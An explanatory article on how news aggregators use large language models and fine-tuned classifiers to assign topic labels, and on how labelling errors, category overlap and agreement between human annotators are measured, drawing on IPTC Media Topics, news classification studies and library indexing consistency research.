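# Reliability of AI topic labelling in automated news aggregation

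## What topic labels do in news aggregation and how errors are measured

A news aggregator is a website or app that collects stories from many publishers and arranges them for readers. To arrange them by subject, it gives each story a topic label, which is a category from a fixed list, such as politics, economy or sport. The list and its category definitions make up the taxonomy. Large services handle too many stories for editors to label by hand. SmartNews delivers more than 400,000 articles a day from over 3,000 media partners, according to MediaPost's *SmartNews Offers App That Features Longer-Form Articles*. Google says people saw over 145,000 sources on Google News in a single month. Software labels the stories instead, and it is now often a large language model (LLM), a program that can follow written instructions after being trained on large amounts of text.

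### From the publisher to the reader

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that a court has ordered a steelworks to cut its emissions, and three other papers run versions of the report within the hour. An aggregator collects all four from the publishers' RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new articles. *news-tldr.com* (Meenan, 2026) describes a small open-source aggregator that Meenan, an engineer, built mostly for personal use. In this aggregator, a cheap language model then extracts each article's key points and keywords, scores its likely impact and flags paid content.

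To find duplicates, the program then gathers articles that share keywords, passes them in batches to the same cheap model for grouping, and sends doubtful cases to a stronger one. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) instead turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and groups the nearest articles. This step is difficult. Ondrejka (2025), SmartNews's chief technology officer, reports in *Introducing agentic news*, an account of how the company's NewsArc app works, that LLMs are still surprisingly sensitive to the order and repetition of the text they receive.

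If an aggregator groups articles before labelling them, each label applies to a whole story. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) used 6,400 articles from about ten days of news, which fell into 4,028 stories. Of these, 3,199 contained a single article, and the largest contained 134. Labelling stories instead of articles would need 37% fewer labels on such a stream, but one mistake on the largest story would misplace 134 articles. Meenan's program instead divides the coverage into category channels before it clusters. If one version of the steelworks report is labelled economy and another environment, the program may never compare them, and the reader gets both.

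Once a story is labelled, the aggregator can put it on a topic page, send it to people who follow the topic, or push it to their phones as an alert. According to Google, algorithms pick the subjects for readers' chosen topics, local news and notifications on Google News, and adjust personal feeds to each reader's settings and past activity. Some services have kept human review for push alerts, the most intrusive of these uses. Axios' *This Japanese news app quietly pushes traffic to millions* (2019) describes how an algorithm at SmartNews selected the alerts and a human team then reviewed them.

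Labels can also be used in advertising and research. An airline may pay to advertise beside travel stories but refuse to appear beside reports of a crash. A media researcher may count labels to find what share of last month's coverage was about the environment. Unlike the other uses, a count can be right even when individual labels are wrong, because errors can cancel out. If ten environment stories are labelled economy and ten economy stories are labelled environment, both monthly totals are still correct, even though twenty stories appear on the wrong page.

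### What a label covers

The steelworks story concerns the environment, a court and an industry, but some systems allow only one label per story. *LLM Student-Teacher Framework for IPTC News Topic Classification* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024) describes one such system. Allowing only one label makes scoring simple, but when categories overlap, a system can be marked wrong for choosing another defensible label.

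Allowing several labels per story removes the need to choose just one, but leaves open how many to apply. In November 2026 Newsroom America, a news site, filed a single story about AI coding agents under seven categories: science and technology, business, media, artificial intelligence, computers and internet, social issues, and New Zealand. The last is a place rather than a subject, and someone scoring it would first need to know whether it should mark where the events happened, where the publisher is based, or who might be interested.

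Topic is only one property of a story, and mixing it with others makes errors hard to define. Genre is the kind of item, so an obituary of a footballer has sport as its topic and obituary as its genre. Kuzman and Ljubešić filtered their texts by genre before topic labelling began. Tone, which researchers usually call sentiment, is a separate classification task with its own test sets. Truth is also separate from topic, so health is the correct label for an article claiming that a fruit juice cures cancer, even though the claim is false.

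### The IPTC taxonomy

Kuzman and Ljubešić took their categories from Media Topics, a subject taxonomy first released in 2010 by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a membership body of news agencies, publishers and vendors. According to IPTC's *Media Topics* page, the taxonomy now has over 1,200 terms in 13 languages and language variants. The terms form a tree of up to five levels, with 17 terms at the top, including "sport", "politics" and "conflict, war and peace". A story about a violin recital might be labelled "classical music", a narrower term within the branch for arts and entertainment. A system can get the narrow term wrong and the branch right, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which level was measured. Most of the experiments on news use only the 17 top-level terms.

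IPTC publishes separate vocabularies for genre and world region, which keeps those properties out of the topic list. The topic list's predecessor, the Subject Codes, had about 1,400 terms in three levels. When IPTC set the requirements for a successor in 2007, it capped the number of terms at 800, excluding sports competitions, so that a journalist could look over the whole list and choose quickly. A proposed term must match the level of detail in other branches, cover something that member organisations report on regularly, and differ in meaning from existing terms.

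IPTC says it releases a new version of the list every two to three months, but its rules protect old labels. Each term has a permanent identifier that IPTC never reuses for a new meaning, and a retired term stays in the list with a note on what should replace it. IPTC does revise definitions. After Carl-Gustav Linden, a researcher based in Norway, pointed out that the terms for schools followed the American system, IPTC (2021) replied that a recent update had already made them more generic. Publishers can also use a companion vocabulary to record whether a person or a machine applied a label. This matters to anyone who wants to use publishers' labels as a standard of correctness, because some newsrooms already have software assign Media Topics.

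### Prompting a large model or training a small one

Zero-shot labelling, the simpler way to label with a language model, needs no labelled examples. The operator writes a prompt with the task, the list of categories with short definitions, and the article, and the model returns a category. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, tested nine LLMs this way. They numbered the labels, asked for a digit, and set the models' randomness control to zero to make the answers more repeatable. The instructions and definitions were in English even when the article was in Croatian or Slovenian.

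When an LLM assigns the labels, changing the taxonomy means editing a paragraph of text. Ondrejka describes journalists at SmartNews editing and testing prompts themselves, which previously required talking to a ranking engineer. However, an LLM can also return labels outside the taxonomy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the weakest model in the comparison by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, did this for 8% of the news articles. Four others (LLaMA 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral Medium 3.1) did so for under 1%. An aggregator has to catch these labels and either prompt the model again or put the story in a catch-all category.

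The alternative is a fine-tuned classifier, a much smaller language model that its developers train on labelled examples to do this one task. It produces a probability for each category on its list, so it cannot invent a category. It needs thousands of labelled examples, which people used to supply. Kuzman and Ljubešić instead used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, to label news texts in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian by zero-shot prompting. They then trained a small multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on those labels. Labelling 29,000 texts took six hours and cost about €230. A weakness of this method is that if the large "teacher" model regularly files court rulings on emissions under economy, the small "student" model learns to do the same.

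The arguments for the second method have mostly been cost and speed. Kuzman and Ljubešić's bill works out at 0.8 cents per text. At SmartNews's volume, that would be around €3,200 a day, or more than €1.1 million a year, for one label per article. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues timed the models on parliamentary speeches. The fine-tuned classifier took 0.02 seconds per text, most LLMs took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. One copy of the classifier could label 400,000 texts in a little over two hours, while an LLM taking one second per text would need four and a half days unless it ran many requests in parallel. *From Clicks to Intent* (2026), on recommendations in financial services, likewise notes that production systems use an LLM's labels to train lightweight classifiers because running the LLM on every record is too slow and expensive.

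Falling prices have weakened that argument considerably. Providers bill by the token, a word fragment, and in late November 2026 Google Cloud charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the instructions and article come to 1,500 tokens and the answer to five, labelling 400,000 articles a day costs about $185, or half that with slower batch processing. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning and answer per article, the daily bill would rise to $680. Meenan's whole aggregator, including summaries, costs at most about $0.20 a day to run, by an estimate that Meenan calls very uncertain, and at that scale training a classifier would not be worth the effort.

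SmartNews, a large company, reached the same conclusion with NewsArc. It started with conventional classifiers and clustering because LLMs were expensive, but by August 2025 Ondrejka reported that its understanding pipeline no longer used any conventional machine learning. SmartNews had a further reason to switch, since it had decided not to train models on its partners' articles, which are the natural training material for a news classifier. High volume still favours small models, especially for a service that must label articles within moments of publication or relabel a large archive, but cost is no longer the only consideration. Control may matter more. An operator who holds a classifier's weights can keep it unchanged for years, whereas Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues observe that results are hard to reproduce when closed models are accessed through a provider's interface.

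### Reading a confusion table

Both methods make mistakes. Evaluators count them by comparing the model's labels with reference labels, which come from people or publishers and serve as the standard. The table below uses invented numbers to show this comparison for 1,000 stories. Each row holds the stories with one reference label, and each column holds the stories to which the model gave one label.

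| Reference label | Model: sport | Model: politics | Model: economy | Model: environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 392 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| Politics | 3 | 335 | 10 | 2 | 350 |
| Economy | 2 | 12 | 196 | 0 | 210 |
| Environment | 1 | 18 | 13 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 398 | 369 | 223 | 10 | 1,000 |

The diagonal from 392 down to 8 holds the correct labels. They add up to 931, so accuracy, the share of all stories with the right label, is 93.1%. However, the model correctly labelled only 8 of the 40 environment stories. It put the other 32 under different topics, including 13 under economy, and the steelworks ruling may be among those 13. These 32 errors have little effect on overall accuracy because environment stories make up only 4% of the sample.

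Precision and recall together show the failure. Precision is the share of stories given a label that deserve it. In the environment column, 8 of the 10 stories the model labelled environment deserved the label, or 80%. Recall is the share of stories deserving a label that receive it. In the environment row, 8 of 40 stories received it, or 20%. A visitor to the environment page would see mostly suitable stories and could not tell that others were missing. A researcher counting labels would put the environment at 1% of coverage, when the reference figure is 4%.

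F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This mean is closer to the lower of the two values, so a category with poor recall gets a low F1 even if its precision is good.

| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Politics | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Economy | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Environment | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

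Macro-F1 is the plain average of the last column, 0.78. It counts every category equally, however few stories each has, which is why it is so much lower than the accuracy. Micro-F1 is calculated from all the decisions pooled together, and when each story has exactly one label it equals the accuracy, 0.93. Reporting only micro-F1 can therefore hide a failing category, just as reporting only accuracy can. When stories can have several labels, each label has its own yes-or-no table, and precision and recall are calculated for each table as before.

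Kappa and alpha measure how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. For kappa, chance agreement is how often the model and the reference would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the proportions of their totals. Both would label 0.400 × 0.398, or 15.9%, of the stories as sport, and over all four categories they would agree on 33.6%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by the largest value that difference could have. Here it is (0.931 − 0.336) / (1 − 0.336), or 0.90. A model that labelled every story as sport would have an accuracy of 40% and a kappa of zero.

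Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two labellers and missing labels. For this table, it is also 0.90. Researchers use it mainly to check the annotators who supply the reference labels. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues accepted annotators whose alpha was close to or above 0.667. At 0.667, annotators still disagree a third as often as they would by chance.

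Neither figure shows the problem with the environment stories, because both, like accuracy, depend mostly on the large categories. Calculating them for one category at a time solves this. The model and the reference agree on whether a story is about the environment in 966 cases out of 1,000, which gives an accuracy of 96.6% but a kappa of only 0.31.

Error measurements for small categories are based on few stories. The Croatian news test set that Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used has 291 articles in 17 categories. The rarest category, "conflict, war and peace", has only 11 articles (3.8%), so a single changed label moves its recall by nine percentage points.

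## Choosing categories that can be told apart

A taxonomy with overlapping categories can cause labelling errors that a better model would not fix. When two categories both fit a story, neither the story nor the category definitions contain the information needed to choose between them.

Some categories are much harder to tell apart than others. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024) compares GPT-4o's labels with those of two people who labelled the same 339 articles using the 17 top-level Media Topics. The two people reached an alpha of 0.73 overall. Agreement among the people and the model exceeded 0.90 for sport and weather, but averaged only 0.43 for "economy, business and finance".

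The fine-tuned classifier's mistakes show where the economy category overlaps with others. It often labelled economy articles about sales of technology products as "science and technology", and those about electricity infrastructure as "environment". "Human interest" and "arts, culture, entertainment and media" are also hard to tell apart, because both can cover celebrities. They differ mostly in whether the treatment is tabloid or serious, which is closer to tone than to subject.

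IPTC's official definitions gave too little guidance to settle such cases, so Kuzman and Ljubešić added examples taken from narrower terms. They also told annotators torn between two labels to look up the story's specific topic in the IPTC tree and choose the label of the branch that held it. For example, someone labelling a report on the power grid does not have to decide whether it is more about business or nature, because IPTC places "electricity" in the economy branch. This works for stories with one obvious narrow topic, which the steelworks ruling lacks.

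### Subject, place and form

Categories inevitably overlap when a single list divides stories by more than one property. If a list contains both "war" and "foreign news", every story about a foreign war fits both.

Publishers' own sections often mix properties in this way. *FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026) built a taxonomy from them. Sobhy took the section of each of 87,637 articles by 13 publishers from its web address, where French news sites usually put it, and grouped the results into 13 families. A family became a category if at least 10 publishers used it and it held at least 3.5% of the articles. Seven families qualified: Société (society), International, Culture & Loisirs (culture and leisure), Politique (domestic politics), Sport, Économie, and Sciences & Technologies. Ten publishers had an environment section, but these sections held only 2.2% of the articles, so Sobhy split their articles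 between Société and Sciences & Technologies.

This method is attractive because its categories match decisions editors already make. However, the list reflects how much publishers write about a subject, which may differ from how much readers want to follow it. An aggregator that adopted these seven categories would have no environment page.

Sobhy matched the seven categories to Media Topics and found counterparts for ten of IPTC's 17 top-level terms. The terms without one included environment, labour, religion and "conflict, war and peace". The International category had no counterpart in IPTC's list because it describes where a story happened rather than what it was about. The table below applies both schemes to invented stories in a French newspaper.

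| Story | Media Topics | French sections |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting in eastern Ukraine | Conflict, war and peace | International |
| An election in Germany | Politics | International |
| A German car maker's profits | Economy, business and finance | International or Économie |
| A vote in Paris on military aid | Politics, or conflict, war and peace | Politique |
| A murder trial in Lyon | Crime, law and justice | Société |

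Sobhy measured the effect by running Kuzman and Ljubešić's classifier on 13,146 of the French articles. It labelled 9.3% of them, or about 1,200, "conflict, war and peace", its third most frequent label. The French scheme puts such stories under International or Politique. An evaluator who compared the two sets of labels directly would count all 1,200 as errors, however well the label described the story. Even with International left out of the scoring, the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.72 when Sobhy counted labels without a French counterpart as errors, and 0.78 when Sobhy ignored those articles.

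No look-up table can translate between the two schemes. An aggregator that records each story's subject and place in separate fields can rebuild a French newspaper's International section by selecting everything that happened outside France, but the label International is not enough to identify a story's subject. The label also depends on who published the story. A French election is domestic politics for Le Monde and foreign news for a British paper, so an aggregator that copied both publishers' sections would split coverage of the election across two pages. IPTC avoids this by keeping world regions in a separate vocabulary.

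Sorting stories by form causes the same trouble as sorting them by place. Six of Sobhy's 13 publishers had an opinion section, but a web address containing "opinion" doesn't identify an article's subject, so Sobhy had a language model categorise those articles from their text.

A clearer case comes from Community Notes, the programme in which users of X write short corrections to posts. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) sorted these notes into 42 categories, including "war & armed conflict", "health & medicine", "satire & humour", "synthetic & manipulated media" and "content accuracy". A note explaining that a video of an air strike is computer-generated fits the categories for war, synthetic media and accuracy. They separated the subjects from the categories describing what a note does when reporting their results, but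 their annotators had to choose from a single list. Two shorter lists, with one choice from each, would have removed the conflict between the two kinds of category.

### Catch-all categories

Every taxonomy needs a catch-all category for stories that fit nowhere else, but it causes errors when its definition also fits stories that belong in other categories. Société, for example, covers four top-level Media Topics (society, health, education, and crime, law and justice), and labellers tend to choose it when they are unsure. When Sobhy tested a classifier on publishers it had not seen, only 58% of the articles it labelled Société belonged in that category.

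Content moderation offers a much larger example. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to record each decision to remove or restrict content in a public database, under one of 17 categories. Fourteen of these name a kind of harmful or illegal content, such as scams or self-harm, and the other three cover whatever remains. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, compared the list with the terms and conditions of 31 large online services.

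The strongest evidence from Ranucci and colleagues is the published list, which anyone can check without a model. The official sub-categories of its residual category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" include nudity, age-specific restrictions, and goods that the platform does not allow, although the list already has specific categories for the protection of minors and for unsafe or prohibited products. They also point out that anything a platform's terms prohibit is, by definition, a violation of those terms. A platform that removes an advertisement for a banned product can therefore correctly choose either category, and has no rule for choosing between them.

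The categories "cyber violence" and "cyber violence against women" also overlap, since the second lies entirely within the first, and platforms write their rules in gender-neutral language. The only way to use the narrower category consistently would be to give it priority whenever it applies.

Ranucci and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 label passages from 447 policy documents, allowing several categories per passage. The catch-all category received 1,330 of the 6,225 assignments (21.4%), more than any specific category. It appeared together with scams in 352 passages and with intellectual property in 313. The other two residual categories, whose definitions do not overlap with the specific ones in this way, received 31 and 5 assignments.

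This pattern fits the argument about overlap, but the classifier was too unreliable to prove it. Ranucci and colleagues checked the classifier on 75 passages against the labels of one annotator, a co-author without legal training. Precision was 0.30, recall 0.43 and F1 0.35. The annotator agreed with about one in eight of the classifier's assignments to the catch-all category. The model or the annotator may have been wrong, or the categories may be impossible to apply consistently, and labels from a single annotator are not enough to tell which. The 21.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how much policy text belongs in the catch-all category.

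The study also reports inconsistent percentages for different kinds of service. In the text, unsafe products account for 17.5% of the assignments for e-commerce sites, and civic discourse accounts for 9.9% of those for Meta's services, but the table lists 20.5% and 15.6%. The table is probably right, because multiplying its percentages for unsafe products by the number of assignments for each kind of service gives about 708 in total, matching the figure reported elsewhere in the paper. Both versions support the finding that one list of categories suits some services much better than others. Unsafe products received under 1% of the assignments for adult sites, and Wikipedia's policies matched only two of the 14 specific categories. An aggregator would have the same problem if it applied a general news taxonomy to a financial newswire, because nearly every story would be labelled economy.

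Ranucci and colleagues cite a figure of 99.8% for how often platforms choose the catch-all category, but it is the share of decisions that platforms based on their own terms. The other 0.2% were based on the illegality of the content. The figure comes from Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024). *Automated Transparency* examined 131 million decisions that platforms reported over ten days in November 2023. The database records the ground for a decision in one mandatory field and the category in another, so a platform that deletes a bullying comment can give its terms as the ground and still choose a specific category for the harm. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that the design of the list helps to explain heavy catch-all reporting, but the 99.8% does not show that catch-all reporting is heavy. The published definitions overlap regardless of this figure.

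A catch-all category might also fill up with violations of commercial rules, which have no category in a list of harms. In the data from Kaushal and colleagues, Google Shopping submitted more than half of all the reports, and its most common complaint, at 37%, was promotional text laid over a product image. Ranucci and colleagues propose a second mandatory field for the kind of rule a platform enforced, such as commercial, procedural or harm-based. This is the same remedy as recording place separately from subject.

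A news aggregator can usually tell a missing category from an overlapping one by reading a sample of the stories in the catch-all category. If most of them would fit an existing category, that category's definition needs to be more precise. If many are about a subject that no category covers, such as housing, the taxonomy may need a new one.

### When definitions change

Revisions can improve a taxonomy, but they also change what existing labels mean. In the largest revision of Media Topics, IPTC (2023) retired 60 terms, moved 79 to new places in the tree and rewrote 81 definitions, mostly in the economy branch. The retired terms included "iron and steel", an obvious label for a story about a steelworks. IPTC also renamed the sub-branch "economic sector" as "products and services" and widened it to cover products as well as the companies that make them. Kuzman and Ljubešić used a version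 from later the same year, and their labellers still had particular trouble with economy.

IPTC has since revised other branches. In 2024 it rewrote 22 definitions, mainly for politics, and a year later it rewrote 16, including the one for the top-level category "environment" (IPTC, 2025). A big revision of the sports branch was still unfinished when IPTC issued a small update in 2026.

A classifier trained on 2023 labels keeps applying the 2023 definition of "environment" until someone retrains it, whereas operators can change a zero-shot prompt at once. Either way, an archive can end up with identical labels that follow different definitions. Operators can guard against this by storing the taxonomy version with every label, and by labelling one sample of stories under both the old and new versions to see how many change category.

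### What merging gains and loses

The simplest way to handle two categories that people confuse is to merge them. Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini name the topics of a tenth of the English-language notes without a fixed list, which produced 118 labels, many of them near-duplicates. They reduced these by hand to 60 categories and gave the list to four annotators, three of whom labelled each note. Agreement was poor, so they merged the categories further, to 42.

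| | 60 categories | 42 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two labellers) | 0.338 | 0.431 |
| Notes on which all three annotators agreed | 17.9% | 28.7% |
| Notes on which the model matched the human majority | 36.2% | 45.9% |

This is partly because fewer categories leave fewer boundaries to disagree about. A list of 60 categories has 1,770 possible pairs, while a list of 42 has 861. Even so, at least one of the three annotators disagreed with the others on 71% of the notes, and the categories still mixed subjects and functions.

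Some of the merges were harmless, such as combining "medical misinformation" with "healthcare misinformation". Others removed distinctions that matter, such as putting vaccines under "health & medicine". Mohammadi and colleagues later attribute the large share of health notes in 2021 and 2022 to the pandemic and the debate over vaccines. This is plausible, but a count of the merged category cannot confirm it. A few merges were odd. "Industrial misinformation" and "energy misinformation" went into "environment & climate", so a false claim about factory output would count as an environmental one.

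Higher agreement is also weak evidence that a merge was a good idea, because merging raises it almost automatically. If an evaluator translates existing labels into broader categories, labels that matched before still match, and some that differed now match too. In the invented example of 1,000 stories, the model found only 8 of the 40 about the environment. Merging environment with economy removes the environment page for readers and turns 13 of the model's errors into correct answers, although the model has labelled every story as before. Accuracy rises from 93.1% to 94.4%, kappa from 0.90 to 0.91 and macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.94.

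Merging two categories makes sense when no page, alert or count depends on the distinction between them. When one does, a low score for the separate category is more useful than a high score for the merged one, because it shows the operator what to fix. Keeping categories separate is also easier to undo, since an operator can combine narrow labels at any time but has to relabel the stories to split a broad category.

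Kuzman and Ljubešić suggest labelling with narrower terms as a possible solution to the overlaps among the top-level categories, but note that the large number of terms makes the task harder. They plan to choose the top-level category first and then a term within it. With that method, choosing the wrong top-level category excludes the correct narrower term.

Letting a story carry two labels is another alternative to merging categories. Mohammadi and colleagues added an optional second label when they applied the 42 categories to the full dataset, but this was after the agreement test, so the kappa of 0.431 does not measure its effect. With an optional label, labellers can also disagree about whether a story's second theme is important enough to record.

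### Rewriting a pair of definitions

Often the better course is to keep both categories and write down where the boundary lies. Suppose an aggregator's taxonomy contains these two definitions:

- Economy: business, industry, energy, jobs and trade.
- Environment: pollution, climate, energy and nature.

Both definitions mention energy, which would produce the confusion over electricity infrastructure that Kuzman and Ljubešić observed. Deleting it from the second definition puts a story about a new power line under economy, but the story about the steelworks ruling still fits both definitions because it concerns industry and pollution. Adding the instruction "choose the main subject" does not help, because labellers disagree about what the main subject is. The definitions need to refer to something a labeller can find in the text, such as the event reported in the headline and first paragraph.

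Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, a paper partly from the moderation company Zentropi, describe a useful format for this. They needed unambiguous policies on subjects such as hate speech to train a labelling model, and gave each policy a definition, a list of what it includes, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. In that format, the two categories might look like this:

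| | Economy | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The main event is a change in prices, output, jobs, investment or a company's finances | The main event harms, protects or measures air, water, land, wildlife or the climate |
| Include | New power lines and power stations; sales of electric cars | Oil spills; emissions figures; limits on pollution |
| Exclude | Rules and rulings meant to limit pollution (use environment) | Effects of those rules on jobs or profits (use economy) |
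| Borderline example | "Steelworks cuts 800 jobs to pay for filters" | "Court orders steelworks to cut emissions" |

Headlines that report both kinds of event, such as "Court orders emissions cut, putting 800 jobs at risk", need one more rule. The operator could give priority to an event that has happened over one that may follow, which would make this an environment story. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but labels are more consistent when everyone applies the same rule than when each labeller uses their own judgement.

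Chakrabarti and colleagues also devised a test for ambiguity that does not require people to label every text. They had a language model paraphrase each policy, then used an LLM-based tool to label the same texts under both versions. They read only the texts whose labels differed, clarified the policy and repeated the process until the F1 between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9.

Suppose the operator tries this on 200 stories. One wording produces 40 environment labels and the other 38, with 33 stories in common. F1 is 2 × 33 / (40 + 38), or 0.85, so the definitions need more work. Most of the 12 stories labelled environment under only one wording are about the price of carbon permits. The operator adds "prices in carbon markets" to the inclusions for economy and runs the test again. This time the wordings produce 37 and 36 environment labels, with 35 in common, and F1 is 0.96.

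Passing this test shows that the labels no longer depend much on phrasing, but not that people would choose the same ones. One model produced both sets of labels and may fill a gap in the definitions the same way each time. Chakrabarti and colleagues also tested only yes-or-no policies about harmful content in English, and applying those is easier than choosing among 17 topics.

The new boundary also means that someone who follows the environment page will miss the story about the 800 jobs, even though an environmental rule caused the cuts. An aggregator that allows several labels per story could avoid this by dropping the exclusions and checking separately for each category whether the story reports an event of that kind or a direct consequence of one.

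Writing rules this detailed for every boundary would be excessive, because 17 categories form 136 pairs. A confusion table shows which pairs cause most of the errors. For the steelworks ruling, the next pair to check would be environment and "crime, law and justice", because the story is also about a court.

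## Building a human-labelled reference sample

Once the definitions are clear, an evaluator needs people to apply them to real stories to produce the reference labels. These people will disagree, and librarians have measured this kind of disagreement since at least the 1960s among indexers, who read documents and assign subject terms to them. Indexers usually give each document several terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted terms.

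### Measuring indexing consistency

Indexing consistency is the degree to which two indexers give the same document the same terms. Hooper's measure, from 1965, divides the number of terms they share by the number of distinct terms that either of them used. Rolling's measure, from 1981, divides twice the number of shared terms by the combined length of the two lists. If the lists contain A and B terms and share N of them:

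- Hooper = N / (A + B − N)
- Rolling = 2N / (A + B)

Suppose one indexer gives the steelworks ruling five terms: air pollution, steel industry, courts, environmental law and regional employment. Another gives it four: air pollution, steel industry, courts and climate policy. They share three of the six distinct terms they used, so Hooper's measure is 3/6, or 50%. Rolling's is 6/9, or 67%.

Rolling's figure is higher than the other unless the lists are identical or share nothing, so studies can be compared only if they used the same measure. Rolling's measure is the same as the F1 score. If the first list is the reference, the second has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. When each story gets exactly one label, both measures can only be 0% or 100% for a given story, and their average is the share of stories on which the labellers agree. Unlike kappa, neither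 measure corrects for chance agreement. This hardly matters when labellers choose from thousands of terms, but it does matter when they choose from a short list of topics.

Both measures also treat every term as equally important. Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, proposed a measure that gives more credit for agreement on important terms. It would suit an aggregator that uses a story's main label to choose its page and the other labels only for search.

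### Articles indexed twice by mistake

Indexers who know they are taking part in a test may work more carefully than usual. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying documents that large databases sometimes index twice by accident. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found 760 such articles in the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical literature. Leininger (2000), in *Interindexer consistency in PsychINFO*, did the same with 60 records in a psychology database. Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, found 97 pairs of records in LILACS, a database of health literature contributed by almost 600 libraries in Latin America and the Caribbean.

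The table gives their main results. The MEDLINE figures come from *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017), which lists Funk and Reid's results by type of term.

| Database | Terms compared | Hooper | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | Checktags (species, sex, age group and similar) | 74.7% | – |
| MEDLINE | Places | 56.6% | – |
| MEDLINE | Subject headings, without checktags or places | 48.2% | – |
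| MEDLINE | All three together | 55.4% | – |
| PsycINFO | Checktags | 66.2% | 77.2% |
| PsycINFO | All indexing terms | 49.0% | 63.3% |
| PsycINFO | Classification codes | 44.2% | 45.0% |
| LILACS | Main subject terms | 36.6% | 48.6% |
| LILACS | All terms | 31.6% | 43.2% |

Checktags probably do best because indexers have to consider them for every article and because they record simple facts, whereas subject headings require more judgement. If two indexers' lists are equally long, a Hooper figure of 48% means that about one heading in three on each list is missing from the other. Funk and Reid still thought that MEDLINE, with its trained indexers and strict quality control, was probably the best that manual indexing could achieve.

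Labelling news should be easier than this, because a labeller chooses among 17 top-level Media Topics, while a MEDLINE indexer had 27,455 headings to choose from in 2015. However, broad categories don't guarantee agreement. PsycINFO classification codes place a record in a general subject area, much as a topic label does. The two measures are almost equal for these codes, which suggests that most records had only one code. Leininger's indexers therefore chose the same subject area less than half the time, although with 60 records the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

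### What makes indexers agree

Indexers agree more about a document's central concepts than about its minor ones. Moreno Fernández and colleagues quote 61.1% for MEDLINE, which appears to be the consistency of headings for central concepts, compared with 48.2% for subject headings in general. But agreeing that a subject belongs in the record is easier than agreeing that it is a main subject. Leininger found a Hooper consistency of 49.3% when comparing one indexer's major terms with all of the other's terms, but only 43.2% when both indexers had to mark a term as major. People who may give a news story only one label always have to choose its main subject, which is the harder task.

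Agreement between labellers also depends on the subject matter. Funk and Reid found that terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals appeared unusually often in MEDLINE articles that had been indexed consistently, while terms for psychology and health care did so in those indexed inconsistently. News labellers similarly agree well on sport and weather but poorly on the economy.

Shorter lists of terms tend to be more consistent, probably because longer ones include more of a document's minor themes. In LILACS, the number of main subject terms had a clear but not strong correlation with their Hooper consistency (−0.39). LILACS indexers can also add optional secondary terms. In the 54 pairs of records where at least one indexer did so, consistency for these terms averaged 9.5%. The average across all 97 pairs was 49.6%, which looks better than the result for the main terms, but it was inflated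 because Moreno Fernández and colleagues counted the other 43 pairs, where neither indexer used secondary terms, as fully consistent. An evaluator who lets labellers add an optional second topic should therefore report how often they agree when at least one of them adds one.

Indexers who share a controlled vocabulary won't use both "cars" and "automobiles" for the same subject, but they can still choose different subjects for the same document. Tonta (1991), in *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library*, compared the subject headings that the two national libraries had given to 82 books. Both used the same list of headings, yet average consistency was 16% for exact matches and 36% for partial ones. Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing consistency*, found 24% and 45% in two samples from a pair of organisations that shared a thesaurus. Reich and Biever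 attributed the disagreement partly to the organisations' different policies, including how many terms to assign.

The LILACS data also suggest that shared habits and training make labelling more consistent. Median consistency was 50% when both records came from the same country and 17% when they came from different countries. Some same-country pairs may have come from a single library, which would help explain the gap, but that would also be an effect of shared habits and training. News labellers likewise need written rules and practice on stories outside the sample.

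### Agreement and correctness

Funk and Reid thought quality could not be measured directly, because there is no single correct way to index a document, so they measured consistency instead. Rolling asked whether consistency could stand in for quality, and Moreno Fernández and colleagues report that most researchers accept a link between the two. Cooper had already argued against relying on such a link in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* (1969). Cooper stated two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected, and refuted both with a counter-example. Cooper concluded that consistency figures would mean little as clues to quality until someone could derive equations relating consistency to successful searching.

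Indexers can agree and all be wrong. Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, gives the example of indexers who rely too much on titles, which tends to make their indexing consistent but bad. Two news labellers who read only the headline "Steel giant loses court battle" might both choose economy, even if the case was about emissions. Training everyone to follow the same crude rule would also produce consistent but bad labels, and would raise the agreement figure.

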